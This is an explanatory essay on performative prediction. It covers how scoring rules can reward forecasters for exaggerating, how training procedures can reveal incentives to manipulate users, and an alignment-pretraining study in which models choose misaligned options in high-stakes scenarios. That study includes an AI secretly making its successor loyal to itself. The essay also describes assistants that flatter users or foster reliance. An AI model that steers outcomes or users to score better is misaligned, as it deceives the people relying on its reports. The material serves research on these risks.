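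Retraining ends up at a forecast of either 10% or 90%. When the forecast is 10%, ten banks in a hundred fail, and when it is 90%, ninety do. The forecasts are correct in both cases, and the expected log loss is 0.325 nats in both, because an event with a 90% chance is as predictable as one with a 10% chance. (At 60% the loss is 0.673.) A developer who looked only at the loss would therefore have no reason to prefer the outcome with eighty fewer failures per hundred banks.

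This objective is misspecified in the sense used so far, because the best score achievable among the accurate forecasts can still accompany an outcome that the newspaper, its readers and the banks all want to avoid. As in Russell's cases, the objective omits something people care about, but here nothing in the retraining process selects actions in order to cause a run. The second newspaper reaches 90% because it started at 70% and kept correcting its errors.

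Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than having a forecaster choose among the fixed points to get a better score, as a forecaster that accounted for its own influence might do. With retraining, the result depends on the starting point and details of the procedure, not on a search for an easily predicted world. That is an advantage, but retraining can still settle on a harmful fixed point, like the one that hurt the depositors in the second newspaper's town. The researchers also suggest using such a predictor only where there is a single, desirable fixed point, which requires knowing a good deal about how people will respond.

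A next-token predictor could be in the same position, since their analysis also applies to log loss, the score used in pretraining. If the newspaper asked a base model to complete the sentence "The probability of a run on the bank is", old news reports would influence its answer, but they could not establish which of the three self-consistent numbers is true, because each becomes true if the newspaper prints it. If many of those reports were about panics, the model might well start at 70%.

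### Calibrated forecasts when people use cutoffs

The fixed-point argument requires a continuous response to the prediction, but institutions often act only when a prediction passes a cutoff. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a survey of 84 works, uses hospital readmission as its example of a self-defeating prediction. A model identifies patients who are likely to return soon after discharge, and the hospital follows up with them to prevent readmission.

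Suppose a group of patients has a 40% chance of readmission without follow-up and a 20% chance with it. The hospital follows up whenever the forecast is 30% or more. After a forecast of 40%, the hospital follows up and 20% are readmitted. Retraining on these records lowers the forecast to 20%, so the hospital stops following up and 40% are readmitted. No forecast can come true, and repeated retraining switches the forecast between 40% and 20%.

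Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated even when the forecasts change the outcomes. Calibration means, for example, that the outcome occurs in 30% of the cases given a 30% forecast. His result covers a stronger condition, multicalibration, which requires the same agreement within many groups of cases as well as overall.

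In the hospital example, the forecaster could toss a coin for each patient and forecast either 30% or slightly less. Half the patients would then get follow-up, and 20% of them would return, compared with 40% of those who got none. Overall, 30% would return, as forecast, so a check that groups nearly identical forecasts would show no error.

Perdomo's general method works without advance knowledge of how people will respond. It uses an existing algorithm that weights its errors from earlier rounds, giving the most weight to similar cases with similar forecasts. The algorithm chooses a forecast at which these weighted errors cancel out, if one exists. Otherwise, it forecasts 1 if the past forecasts were too low across the whole range, or 0 if they were too high. After n rounds, the final forecaster picks one of the n resulting prediction rules at random for each new case.

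The calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. In many settings, finding such a forecaster takes about as much data and computation as ordinary learning from fixed data. The response to a forecast can be any function, including one that jumps where people use cutoffs. The result assumes that forecasts change only the outcomes and not the features the forecaster uses, so it would not cover borrowers who rearrange their finances to improve their scores.

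Morgenstern's pessimism about accuracy is therefore hard to defend, at least for calibration and under these assumptions. But calibration may not be very useful. In the hospital example, the calibrated forecaster leaves half the patients without follow-up. A forecaster that always predicted 40% would lead to follow-up care for every patient, and that care would make every prediction wrong.

Perdomo's example shows that a calibrated forecaster can do badly even at prediction. An event has probability p + 0.01 after any forecast p up to 0.5, and p − 0.01 after any higher forecast. A forecaster that switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it can be calibrated to any desired precision. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, which is as bad as any forecast can do here. With a forecast of 0, the event would happen 1% of the time and the expected squared error would be only 0.01,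 and a forecast of 1 would do equally well.

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. Kehrenberg and colleagues likewise say the performatively optimal model is typically more desirable, because it has the lowest risk. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stable predictions, which are honest reports of what will happen once the predictions are made.

Much of this disagreement depends on what the loss measures. Performative prediction allows any loss, including one that counts readmissions or defaults, and people may want a model to reduce such a loss by influencing outcomes. Squared error and log loss measure only how far forecasts are from outcomes. In Perdomo's example, steering towards 0 and steering towards 1 score equally well, whether the event is a recovery or a death. The preference for stable forecasts therefore seems better founded for a predictor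 trained on accuracy alone, although the bank run shows that stable forecasts can still be harmful.

### Evidence from models in use

Fybish and Susnjak illustrate a self-fulfilling prediction with a model that estimates a patient's chance of dying. If doctors see a high estimate and withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient may die because of that decision, and the recorded outcome will match the prediction.

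Such a model could pass an accuracy check while doing harm. Suppose a hundred patients each have an estimated 90% chance of death, and sixty would die with full treatment and ninety without it. If doctors withdraw treatment from all of them, ninety die, thirty more than with full treatment, and the estimate is perfectly calibrated. Retraining on the new records would only confirm the estimate.

Accuracy checks can also make a sound prediction look wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate in order to give those students extra help. When the help works, the students graduate and the model appears to have been wrong.

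These examples explain the mechanism but don't measure it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) cites earlier research that documents such effects in several fields. The property company Zillow's published estimates of house prices affect what houses sell for. Banks' predictions about borrowers determine interest rates and so change the borrowers' finances. Predictions of an illness's severity influence treatment and therefore survival. The paper also cites the Pygmalion effect, in which people perform better when others expect more of them, as researchers have found in education, sport and organizations. These cases are good reason to think that performative prediction is common, but the list doesn't include the sizes of the effects, and none of the cases involves a language model.

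Measuring how much a prediction changes the outcome is difficult even for a company that has all the data. A lender's model normally gives the same prediction to every applicant with the same features. If applicants with a certain history default often, the lender cannot tell from its records whether they defaulted because of their finances or because its prediction led to a high interest rate. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that in general such records do not determine the answer, even if they include the predictions.

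They identify three situations in which the records can be enough. In the first, the predictions contain some randomness, so similar applicants receive different ones. In the second, the predictions take only a few distinct values while the outcome depends smoothly on the features, so applicants just either side of a cutoff are nearly alike except for the prediction. In the third, the deployed model is a more complicated function of the features than their direct effect on the outcome, which allows an analyst to separate the two statistically.

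A developer who ignores how predictions affect outcomes may misjudge a new model before releasing it. In a simple version of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' set-up, the outcome is a function of the features plus α times the prediction, where α is the strength of the performative effect. A model that fits the data gathered under an old predictor loses accuracy once a new predictor is in use. The loss grows with the square of α and with the average squared difference between the two predictors' outputs. The developer can anticipate this loss only by estimating the effect of the predictions, so the researchers urge companies to record what their models predicted along with what happened afterwards.

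## What accuracy scores reward once predictions have effects

The newspaper that retrained its model on bank failures took each round's failure rate as given and moved its forecast to match. A forecaster that knows how readers will respond can instead work out what each possible forecast would lead to and publish the one with the best expected score. Common scores are meant to make forecasters honest, but here they usually reward a false report.

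### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Let p be the forecast, with pᵢ the probability it gives to outcome i, and let S(p, i) be the score if i happens. If the true probabilities are q, the expected score is

S(p, q) = Σ qᵢ · S(p, i)

The rule is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than the truth, meaning that S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q. It is strictly proper if every false forecast has a lower expected score than the truth.

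Some natural rules fail this test. Suppose a television station pays its weather forecaster p dollars if it rains and 1 − p dollars if it stays dry, where p is the announced chance of rain. The forecaster earns the most on average by always claiming certainty. When the true chance is 70%, for example, announcing 70% earns an average of 58 cents, while announcing 100% earns 70 cents.

The log score, S(p, i) = log pᵢ, is strictly proper, and it is the negative of the log loss used in pretraining. If the forecast can't affect the entropy of the outcome, the forecaster can lower the expected loss only by reducing the divergence between the true distribution and the forecast, which is zero when the two match.

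Squared error works similarly. For a single event with true probability q, the expected squared error of a forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, and the second measures how uncertain the event is.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes. John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. Without it, the true probability becomes a function f(p) of the forecast p, and the forecast can change both terms.

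### A forecast worth exaggerating

Suppose a village theatre appeals for money to mend its roof, and a trusted forecaster publishes the probability p that it will reach its target. People give more readily to an appeal they expect to succeed, so the actual probability is

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

A forecast of 0% leaves the appeal with a 30% chance, and a forecast of 100% raises this to 80%. The only self-consistent forecast is 60%, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Here is how several reports would score:

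| Report | Actual probability | Mismatch (p − f)² | Uncertainty f(1 − f) | Expected squared error | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| 70% | 65% | 0.003 | 0.228 | 0.230 | 0.653 |
| 82% | 71% | 0.012 | 0.206 | 0.218 | 0.638 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.023 | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.655 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 | infinite |

The expected squared error simplifies to 0.30 − 0.1p, so it falls as the reported probability p rises and is lowest when the forecaster announces that success is certain. One in five such appeals would then fail. The false report still has a lower expected loss than the honest one (0.20 against 0.24) because it makes the outcome less uncertain.

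Under log loss, the forecaster stops earlier, because the loss is infinite when something happens that the forecast had ruled out. The best report is about 82%, which makes success about 71% likely. Compared with the honest report, entropy falls by 0.073 nats and divergence rises by 0.038, so the expected loss is lower.

In the bank run, retraining could lead to a harmful outcome but settled on correct forecasts, whereas here the forecast itself is wrong. A designer who chose either score to get true probabilities has chosen a misspecified objective, because the report with the best expected score is false. The exaggeration helps the theatre, but the score doesn't measure that benefit, and the same numbers could describe a petrol shortage that drivers help to cause by filling their tanks early.

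### Why a small exaggeration pays

If the forecaster raises its forecast from 60% to 61%, the actual probability rises to 60.5%. The mismatch between the two adds 0.000025 to the expected squared error, while the lower uncertainty removes 0.001025, about forty times as much. For small changes in the forecast, the gain from lower uncertainty is larger because it is roughly proportional to the change, while the penalty grows with the square of the mismatch.

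Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proved a general version of this for outcomes that drift towards the forecast, as in the theatre example. Under any strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike, a forecaster honestly reporting the probability of an uncertain event could improve their expected score by reporting a slightly higher number if the probability is above 50%, or a slightly lower one if it is below 50%. The exception is a probability of exactly 50%.

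Chan also let users audit the forecaster and impose an expected fine that grows with the size of the misreport. This fine is tiny near the honest report too, so no finite fine makes honesty the best choice, although a larger fine brings the best report closer to the honest one. In the theatre example under squared error, an expected fine of half the squared distance from 60% moves the best report from 100% to 70%, and a fine ten times as large moves it to 61%.

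The forecaster sometimes gains by sounding less confident. Chan's other model covers elections in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. Suppose a candidate would have an 80% chance of winning if the forecast were a neutral 50%, and that chance falls towards 50% as the forecast approaches either extreme. Chan's formula then gives a self-consistent forecast of about 73%. Under squared error and without audits, the forecaster does best by announcing about 68%, because understating the lead raises the candidate's chance to 76% and so makes the result more certain.

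*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of this analysis, compares the forecaster to a trader in a betting market. The trader buys tickets that pay a dollar if an event happens, starting with the cheapest and normally stopping when the price reaches the event's probability. But if buying one more ticket at a slight loss makes the event more likely, all the tickets the trader already holds gain value. The trader can therefore benefit from paying more than a ticket is worth, and an observer who takes the final price as the trader's honest opinion will then be misled.

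Oesterheld and colleagues show that changing to another strictly proper rule does not solve the problem in general. For any such rule and any forecast that leaves every outcome possible, they construct a response f for which that forecast is the only fixed point but another report scores higher. Their proof starts with a world that matches whatever the forecaster reports, so every report is honest, and some score higher than others because they are more certain. The proof then shifts the world's response very slightly towards the chosen forecast. This makes all other reports slightly inaccurate, but a report that scored well above the chosen forecast before the shift still scores higher.

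Suppose f(p) = 0.03 + 0.95p. The only fixed point is again 60%, where the expected squared error is 0.24. Reporting 100% makes the event 98% likely and gives an expected squared error of 0.02.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that such cases are the norm when nature draws f at random from a sufficiently smooth and spread-out family of functions. With probability 1, no report strictly between the extremes is then both optimal and a fixed point. For a single event, a report can be both only by coincidence, because either the outcome must not respond to small changes in the forecast at that point, or the expected score of an honest forecast must be level there. Under log loss, it is level only at 50%. The theorem concerns exact honesty, so it leaves open whether the typical error is large enough to matter.

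### How large the error can be

To bound the error, Oesterheld and colleagues use a fact about every strictly proper rule. Let G(p) = S(p, p) be the expected score of an honest forecast. G is strictly convex, so its graph curves upwards like a bowl. For a single event, and assuming that f and G are smooth, their bound on the best-scoring report becomes

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| · |G′(p)| / G″(p)

The left side is the error in the report. On the right, f′ is how strongly the actual probability responds to the forecast, and G′ is how quickly the score for an honest report changes as the event becomes more likely. Their product is the incentive to exaggerate. G″, the curvature of G, determines how heavily the rule penalizes a small misreport.

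For the log score, G′/G″ equals p(1 − p) · ln(p/(1 − p)), which never exceeds about 0.224 in absolute value. The error is therefore at most about 0.224 times the steepest slope of f. The ratio reaches its maximum at a report of about 82.4%, almost exactly the best report in the theatre example, so the error of 11 percentage points there is about as large as it can be under log loss with a slope of one half. Under squared error, the limit is half the steepest slope, or 25 points in the same example, and the actual error was 20 points.

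The report can be further from the fixed point than from the actual probability. If the slope of f never exceeds some number L below 1, the distance to the fixed point is at most the limit on the error divided by 1 − L. In the theatre example under log loss, this gives 22 points, the distance from 60% to 82%. As L approaches 1, this bound on the distance stops being useful. With f(p) = 0.03 + 0.95p, a report of 100% is only 2 points too high but 40 points from the fixed point. Checking only the report's accuracy would not show a user how far the forecaster had moved the outcome.

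Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with squared error and five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear responses, of which 948 produced a result within the time limit. The error, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and actual probabilities, averaged 0.100. This is about the same as overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by the same amount. A quarter of the errors were below 0.042 and a quarter above 0.138. Errors tended to be larger when the world responded more strongly to the forecast, and larger still when the self-consistent forecast was far from giving all five outcomes equal chances.

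The researchers conclude that errors of more than 5–10% are common in this toy setting. The result doesn't show how common they would be in practice, because the simulated forecasts strongly influenced outcomes. The published line of best fit implies that the response at its most sensitive averaged about 0.56 times the change in the forecast, slightly more than in the theatre example. Few real forecasts move their outcomes that much. Treutlein and colleagues concede that one yes-or-no forecast from an AI system may not change the world much, but suggest that the system's influence could add up over many forecasts.

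For a single event, a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing an unusual strictly proper rule. If G(p) = e^(Kp), then G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere, so a large enough K keeps the report close to the actual probability. But the penalty for a small misreport then varies greatly with the actual probability. Limiting the error to one percentage point when the slope is at most one half requires K = 50, which makes the penalty about 4,000 times as large at a probability of two thirds as at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a model trained with such a rule might learn to predict well near two thirds and badly near one half. They also prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has uneven penalties, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

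With three or more outcomes, as when a language model chooses among thousands of tokens, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. Some different forecasts would then earn the same score if they were honest, and a forecaster can shift its report between them. The proof constructs a world in which this shift moves the actual probabilities towards a higher-scoring region. For weak responses, the proof shows that some error is unavoidable, but this error, measured as a straight-line distance, is only about 0.013 times the strength of the response. The theorem therefore leaves room for a fairly good rule.

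### Choosing between self-consistent forecasts

When there are several fixed points, an honest forecaster can choose among them, and the shape of G determines which one scores best. A fixed point p scores G(p). Because G is bowl-shaped, a fixed point between two others always scores lower than at least one of them. Log loss and squared error treat the event and its opposite alike, so G is lowest at 50% and rises towards both ends, and whichever of two fixed points is farther from 50% always scores higher.

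In the bank-run example, this eliminates the fixed point at a 60% chance of a run. The other two, at 10% and 90%, tie under both scores. But a forecaster that knows f does not have to report a fixed point. Among low reports, the best under log loss is about 5%, which makes a run roughly 9% likely and gives an expected loss of 0.301. Reporting 97% instead makes a run about 94% likely and lowers the expected loss to 0.252.

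The forecaster therefore scores best by announcing the panic. This is because readers in this example happen to respond in a way that lets a forecast push the probability of a panic closer to 100% than to 0%, not because the forecaster has a preference about banks. The retrained newspaper ended up forecasting a panic only if its forecast started above 60%. A forecaster that maximized its expected score would do so from any starting point.

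Treutlein and colleagues show that a strictly proper rule can also favour a particular outcome. With G(p) = p², a fixed point at which the event is more likely always scores higher than one at which it is less likely. With G(p) = (1 − p)², the order is reversed. Under both rules, honest forecasts get the best expected score when forecasts have no effect. In the bank example, the first rule favours the 90% fixed point and the second favours the 10% one. The exponential rule has the same kind of bias as the first, so it could keep the forecaster almost perfectly accurate and still give it a strong reason to prefer the panic.

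A designer could choose a scoring rule that favours the safe outcome, but would then have to decide which outcome is good and build that preference into the score. This brings back the difficulty of specifying what people want, which a pure accuracy score had seemed to avoid.

### Forecasts for options that nobody tries

Many forecasts affect the world only because someone uses them to make a decision. Boeken and colleagues consider asking for a separate forecast for each option. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, each has one correct answer that does not depend on what the forecaster says. For example, the hospital that followed up with patients after a high readmission forecast could ask for the readmission risk both with and without follow-up.

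A correct answer then exists, but the forecaster may still gain by giving a false one. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Suppose the options are two treatments, one that cures half of patients and one that cures a quarter, and the doctor uses whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor chooses the better treatment, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the better treatment cures only 20% and correctly forecasts 25% for the other, the doctor chooses the other, and the expected squared error is about 0.19.

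The lie halves the number of cures, and it can't be detected from the records because nobody receives the treatment it concerned. Anyone checking the forecaster's accuracy would find it well calibrated on every case they could examine. The motive, as in the theatre example, is that a 25% chance is easier to predict than a 50% chance.

Boeken and colleagues also prove that if the choice can depend on the forecasts in any way, ordinary scoring rules, apart from trivial ones such as a constant payment, cannot guarantee correct forecasts even for the option that someone takes. Avoiding this problem requires restricting how people choose or using more information than a single outcome provides.

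### A forecaster that knows its influence

All these results concern a forecaster that knows f and chooses the report with the highest expected score, taking into account the report's effect on the outcome. In the terms of performative prediction, this is the optimal report, which may differ from a stable one. A forecaster that took the true probability as given would instead move its report to match that probability, as the retrained model did, and could settle only at a fixed point.

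Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI system trained on historical data might be a forecaster of this second kind, since it may never learn to consider the effects of its predictions. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein leave this question open in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. Historical data contain no cases in which the system's prediction affected the outcome, so a system that would take its own influence into account and one that would ignore it can fit the data equally well.

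A model cannot change the text that pretraining scores it on, so the match between the log score and the pretraining loss does not settle the question. The theorems and simulations describe an ideal forecaster that maximizes its score with full knowledge of its influence. They do not show that a language model is such a forecaster.

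## Which training procedures reward influence on the world

Whether a predictor learns to exploit its influence on the world depends partly on the training procedure. Two procedures can use the same loss even though only one of them rewards the model for making its future data easier to predict.

### Hidden and revealed incentives

A learner's outputs can change the data it receives later, which Krueger and colleagues call auto-induced distributional shift. Sometimes the shift is intended, as when a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions prevents the crashes it predicts. But a news recommender can also make clicks easier to predict by driving away readers with unusual tastes, when the publisher wanted better predictions about the readers it already had.

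An incentive to cause such a shift can exist without a learner ever finding it. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive "revealed" to a learner that, with enough capacity and training, would come to act on it more often than chance, and "hidden" from a learner that would not. A learner "pursues" the incentive if it actually acts on it.

For example, any model would score better on a test if it had memorized the answers. In ordinary machine learning, developers hide this incentive by keeping the test questions out of training. A recommender likewise has an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers, which stays hidden if its training never connects a recommendation with who visits the next day. Even if training reveals the incentive, the recommender may not pursue it, perhaps because it can't work out which articles would make those readers leave.

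This makes experiments hard to interpret, since a learner that behaves well may be too weak to behave badly. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests so simple that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### Sacrificing one prediction to make another easier

In their supervised test, the learner has no inputs and repeatedly predicts two numbers, here called A and B. Both are random with mean zero, so the best prediction for each under squared error is 0. B always has a variance of 1. A also varies, unless the learner predicted more than 0.5 for B in the previous round, in which case A is exactly 0.

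The intended solution is to predict 0 for both A and B. Predicting just over 0.5 for B, whose mean is 0, adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in that round but removes all of A's variance from the error in the next. If A's usual variance is more than 0.25, a learner can therefore lower its total error over many rounds by making a bad prediction for B every time.

Plain gradient descent almost always found the intended solution. Each update moves the two predictions closer to the numbers that appeared. Since B averages zero, the prediction for B moves towards 0. That prediction can make A easier to predict in the next round, but the gradient has no term for this effect.

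The results changed when the researchers added population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. This method trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then makes small random changes to every learner's settings. Although each learner still used gradient descent on the same squared error, learners in large populations often failed the test. A learner that happened to predict more than 0.5 for B had a low error on A, so it ranked near the top and was copied. Larger populations were more likely to contain such a learner, and more frequent copying gave it more chances to spread.

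In a companion test, a reinforcement learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point in the current round and raised it by one point in the next. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should always have defected. It did so under ordinary training, but population-based training again often produced cooperation.

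Part of the reason is that copying the winners rewards results over a longer period than a single update does. But cooperation also appeared when copying happened after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperators tend to have high scores in any given round, and selection on that round's score can favour them. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, made a similar mistake without any population. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only after being given a particular starting state and one artificial memory. Setting a learner to consider only immediate reward therefore does not guarantee that it will behave as if later rewards didn't exist.

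Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. The learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that makes A easier to predict moves on and a competitor gets the easier round. Because selection depends on how learners rank against each other, the sacrifice no longer helps the learner that made it. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. It worked less well with small populations and very frequent copying, where learners in the prisoner's dilemma still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

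### A simulated news service

The researchers then simulated a service that recommends news to ten types of user from ten types of article. Showing an article to one type of user raises that type's interest in the topic, and users who like what they see visit more often. A small neural network learns to predict which article each visitor will click. They trained twenty of these networks in parallel, either independently or with copies of the most accurate replacing the least accurate.

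With selection, the networks became accurate faster, but their users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted more quickly. After a few hundred steps, nearly all visitors typically belonged to a single type. Selection caused more change than ordinary training only among networks that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level it caused less, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before selection can favour its influence on users.

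Here, context swapping barely affected how much the users changed under selection, and it slowed learning in the networks trained without selection. This is probably because the copies of the simulated service diverge. A network adapted to one group of users is then swapped to another, which disrupts its ordinary learning as well as its influence.

These 2020 experiments used tiny learners and simulated users whom the researchers had programmed to change, and the results held only when the mix of users could change faster than their interests. They are therefore not evidence of how much any real recommender has changed its audience. They do show that developers can alter what a learner does without changing its loss, by adding a step that many engineers would consider routine tuning. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance metric specifies only the ends, while the choice of learning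 algorithm helps to specify the means. So a training objective that looks harmless under one procedure may be misspecified under another.

### Updates that take the data as given

The theatre appeal, where f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, shows where the procedures part ways. Under squared error, the slope of the expected loss has two parts:

slope = 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p) · (1 − 2p)

The term 2(p − f(p)) is twice the gap between the forecast and the actual probability. Ordinary gradient descent takes the outcome as given, so it follows only this term. The term is zero at 60%, the self-consistent forecast, so learning stops there.

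The other term comes from the forecast's effect on the outcome, and at 60% it equals 0.5 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.1. The loss therefore still falls as the forecast rises, and a learner that follows the full slope keeps raising its forecast until it reaches 100%.

In general, updates that treat the data as given lead towards performatively stable predictions, and updates that include the learner's own effect lead towards performatively optimal ones. Oesterheld and colleagues place several familiar procedures on the stable side. Besides repeated retraining, they show that repeated gradient descent, prediction markets and no-regret learning all lead to fixed points or close to them. (A no-regret learner aims to do about as well as the best single forecast would have done on the outcomes that occurred.)

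A developer can include the learner's effect by estimating f and differentiating through it, which requires a model of how people respond. Trial and error requires no such model. If the developer publishes different forecasts in different villages and keeps whichever had the lowest error, the errors already reflect how people responded to each forecast. Population-based training found the trick with B by trial and error, although no part of the algorithm represented the connection between B and A.

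Neither rule always holds. Retraining may never converge, selection may be too weak to find anything, and influence can enter an update through a correlation, as the Q-learning runs show. Performatively optimal predictions are also not always manipulative, as the collision warnings show. But when the score measures only accuracy, a procedure that includes the learner's effect on the world will reward the learner for making people more predictable whenever it can do so.

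### Old text and recycled text

Training in a single pass over existing text does not reward influence on the world, because the model cannot affect text that was written before it. Adding population-based training would not change this, because selection can reveal a hidden incentive but this setup has none.

People publish text that language models generate, and developers later collect it from the web to train new models. The divergence that training lowers is therefore partly a divergence from earlier models.

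In the extreme case, each model trains only on text written by the model before it. Suppose a model completes "If you break a mirror, you get" with "seven" 70% of the time and "shards" 30% of the time. It writes 100 continuations, and its successor learns their frequencies exactly. If, by chance, 74 are "seven" and 26 are "shards", the successor will write "seven" 74% of the time. The successor's own samples will then vary around 74%, with no tendency to return to 70%.

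The chance that two random continuations differ measures the variety that remains. It starts at 42%. If each generation learns from n samples, this chance is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each generation. With n = 100, it averages about 15% after 100 generations. Eventually one continuation disappears, and later models cannot recover it from their data. This loss of variety is called model collapse. Rare phrases and facts are most at risk because a sample can easily miss them.

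The result resembles what a manipulative predictor might aim for. Once every model writes "seven", the text is perfectly predictable and the loss on new text is zero. But no update rewarded any model for bringing this about. A model that wrote more repetitively would lower its successor's loss but not its own, because its own training was already over. The drift also has no preferred direction. In this example, "shards" takes over 30% of the time, even though it starts as the less common continuation.

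Keeping the old data preserves nearly all of the variety. Suppose the original 100 continuations stay in the collection, each model adds 100 more, and every new model trains on all of it. By the tenth batch, the new text is only a tenth of the total, so a chance imbalance in it shifts the overall mix only a tenth as much. The average loss of variety at batch k falls to 1/(100k²), and these losses add up to less than 0.7% however long the process continues. On average, the chance that two continuations differ stays above about 41.7%, even though almost all of the text eventually comes from models.

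That calculation covers only random sampling error. If people consistently publish the likelier outputs and discard the odd ones, each new batch is biased in the same direction, and accumulating data slows the shift but doesn't stop it. Repetitive text would then become more common because of what people choose to publish, again without the model being rewarded for influencing them.

Developers could turn this into a reward for influence by running many such chains of models and keeping the chain whose latest model had the lowest loss on that chain's own new text. That would favour chains that had made their text monotonous. Scoring every chain on the same set of older human writing would avoid the problem and severely penalize a model that had forgotten the word "shards".

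### Choosing between versions by how they perform in use

During training, developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and later decide which to release. If they compare the checkpoints on text or questions that none of them could have affected, this choice does not reward influence. The choice may reward influence if they release several checkpoints to different users and compare the results.

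Suppose three checkpoints of a forecasting model give the theatre appeal a 50%, 60% and 70% chance of success. The developers could publish the 60% forecast everywhere, record the other two privately and score all three on the same appeals. Or they could publish each forecast in its own group of villages and score it on what happens there:

| Checkpoint's forecast | Expected squared error, all scored on the same appeals | Expected squared error, each scored where it was published |
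|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The private comparison selects the accurate checkpoint, while the trial in separate villages selects the exaggerated one. The trial is still the better experiment statistically, because it measures the actual effects of each version. If the developers then repeated the trial with small variations on the winner, they would gradually move towards a model that predicts certain success.

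Companies that run assistants have reasons to look at measures other than accuracy, such as user ratings or how many people return. Influence on users can raise these measures more directly than it raises accuracy, for example when an assistant flatters people or makes them reliant on it. Choosing which version to ship based on these measures can therefore reward influence, even if pre-training does not.

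This matters more when there is more selection. Choosing the best of five checkpoints twice a year conveys far less information than the many small updates in pretraining, and is unlikely to produce an elaborate strategy by itself. It can still favour a simple tendency that some of the checkpoints already have. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, large populations and frequent copying made failure more common, so a company that automatically compares hundreds of variants every day would have more reason to worry.

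### Forecasters trained by reward

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a language model to forecast. They give it a question, such as whether a parliament will pass a bill by June, and it writes its reasoning and a probability. Once the answer is known, a scoring rule turns the probability into a reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat reasoning that led to high rewards.

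A forecast cannot affect the outcome of a question that was resolved before the model answered it. A forecaster trained in 2025 or 2026 on such questions therefore gets no reward for influence, even though developers hide the answers from it and the events may have happened after its pretraining data ended. In this respect the training resembles pretraining, although it uses reinforcement learning.

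The reward for a forecast includes the forecast's effect on the outcome if the model forecasts open questions, people read the forecasts, and the developers later train on the results. For the theatre appeal, reinforcement learning will eventually favour 70% over 60%, as the trial in separate villages does. Training on the same results with an ordinary supervised loss would not, because it would use the outcome only as a target. Two developers with identical records and the same scoring rule could therefore end up with different forecasters, one honest and one that exaggerates.

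The reward for exaggeration is small compared with the random variation in the outcomes of individual appeals. The difference of 0.01 in expected squared error would be twice its standard error only after about 1,800 appeals at each of the two forecasts. A model trained on a few hundred live questions, most of which it can barely affect, would probably learn little from this signal, but one whose forecasts reach many people on many similar questions could learn more.

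The details of the reward also matter. Some reinforcement learning methods sample several answers to the same question and reward each by how far it beats the group's average. If only one of the forecasts is published, all of them are scored against the same outcome. A more predictable outcome lowers every forecast's error by the same amount, so the benefit cancels when each is compared with the average, and training leads back towards 60% if the forecasts differ only slightly. As in context swapping, this works because the learner shares the gain from its influence with its competitors.

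### Text that predicts misbehaving AI

Training can also make a forecast come true without any of these rewards. Pretraining text contains many predictions about AI, from science fiction to research on how AI systems might deceive their developers. A base model learns from them what text about an AI tends to contain. If someone then tells the model that it is an AI assistant and asks what it does next, the model may predict misbehaviour, and the software around it carries out whatever the model writes.

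Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, they added about 1% of synthetic documents to the ordinary text, such as news articles, stories and lecture transcripts, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

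The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI that is designing its successor can make the successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held out the rest. The base models chose the misaligned option at these rates:

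| Training text | Questions covered by the documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

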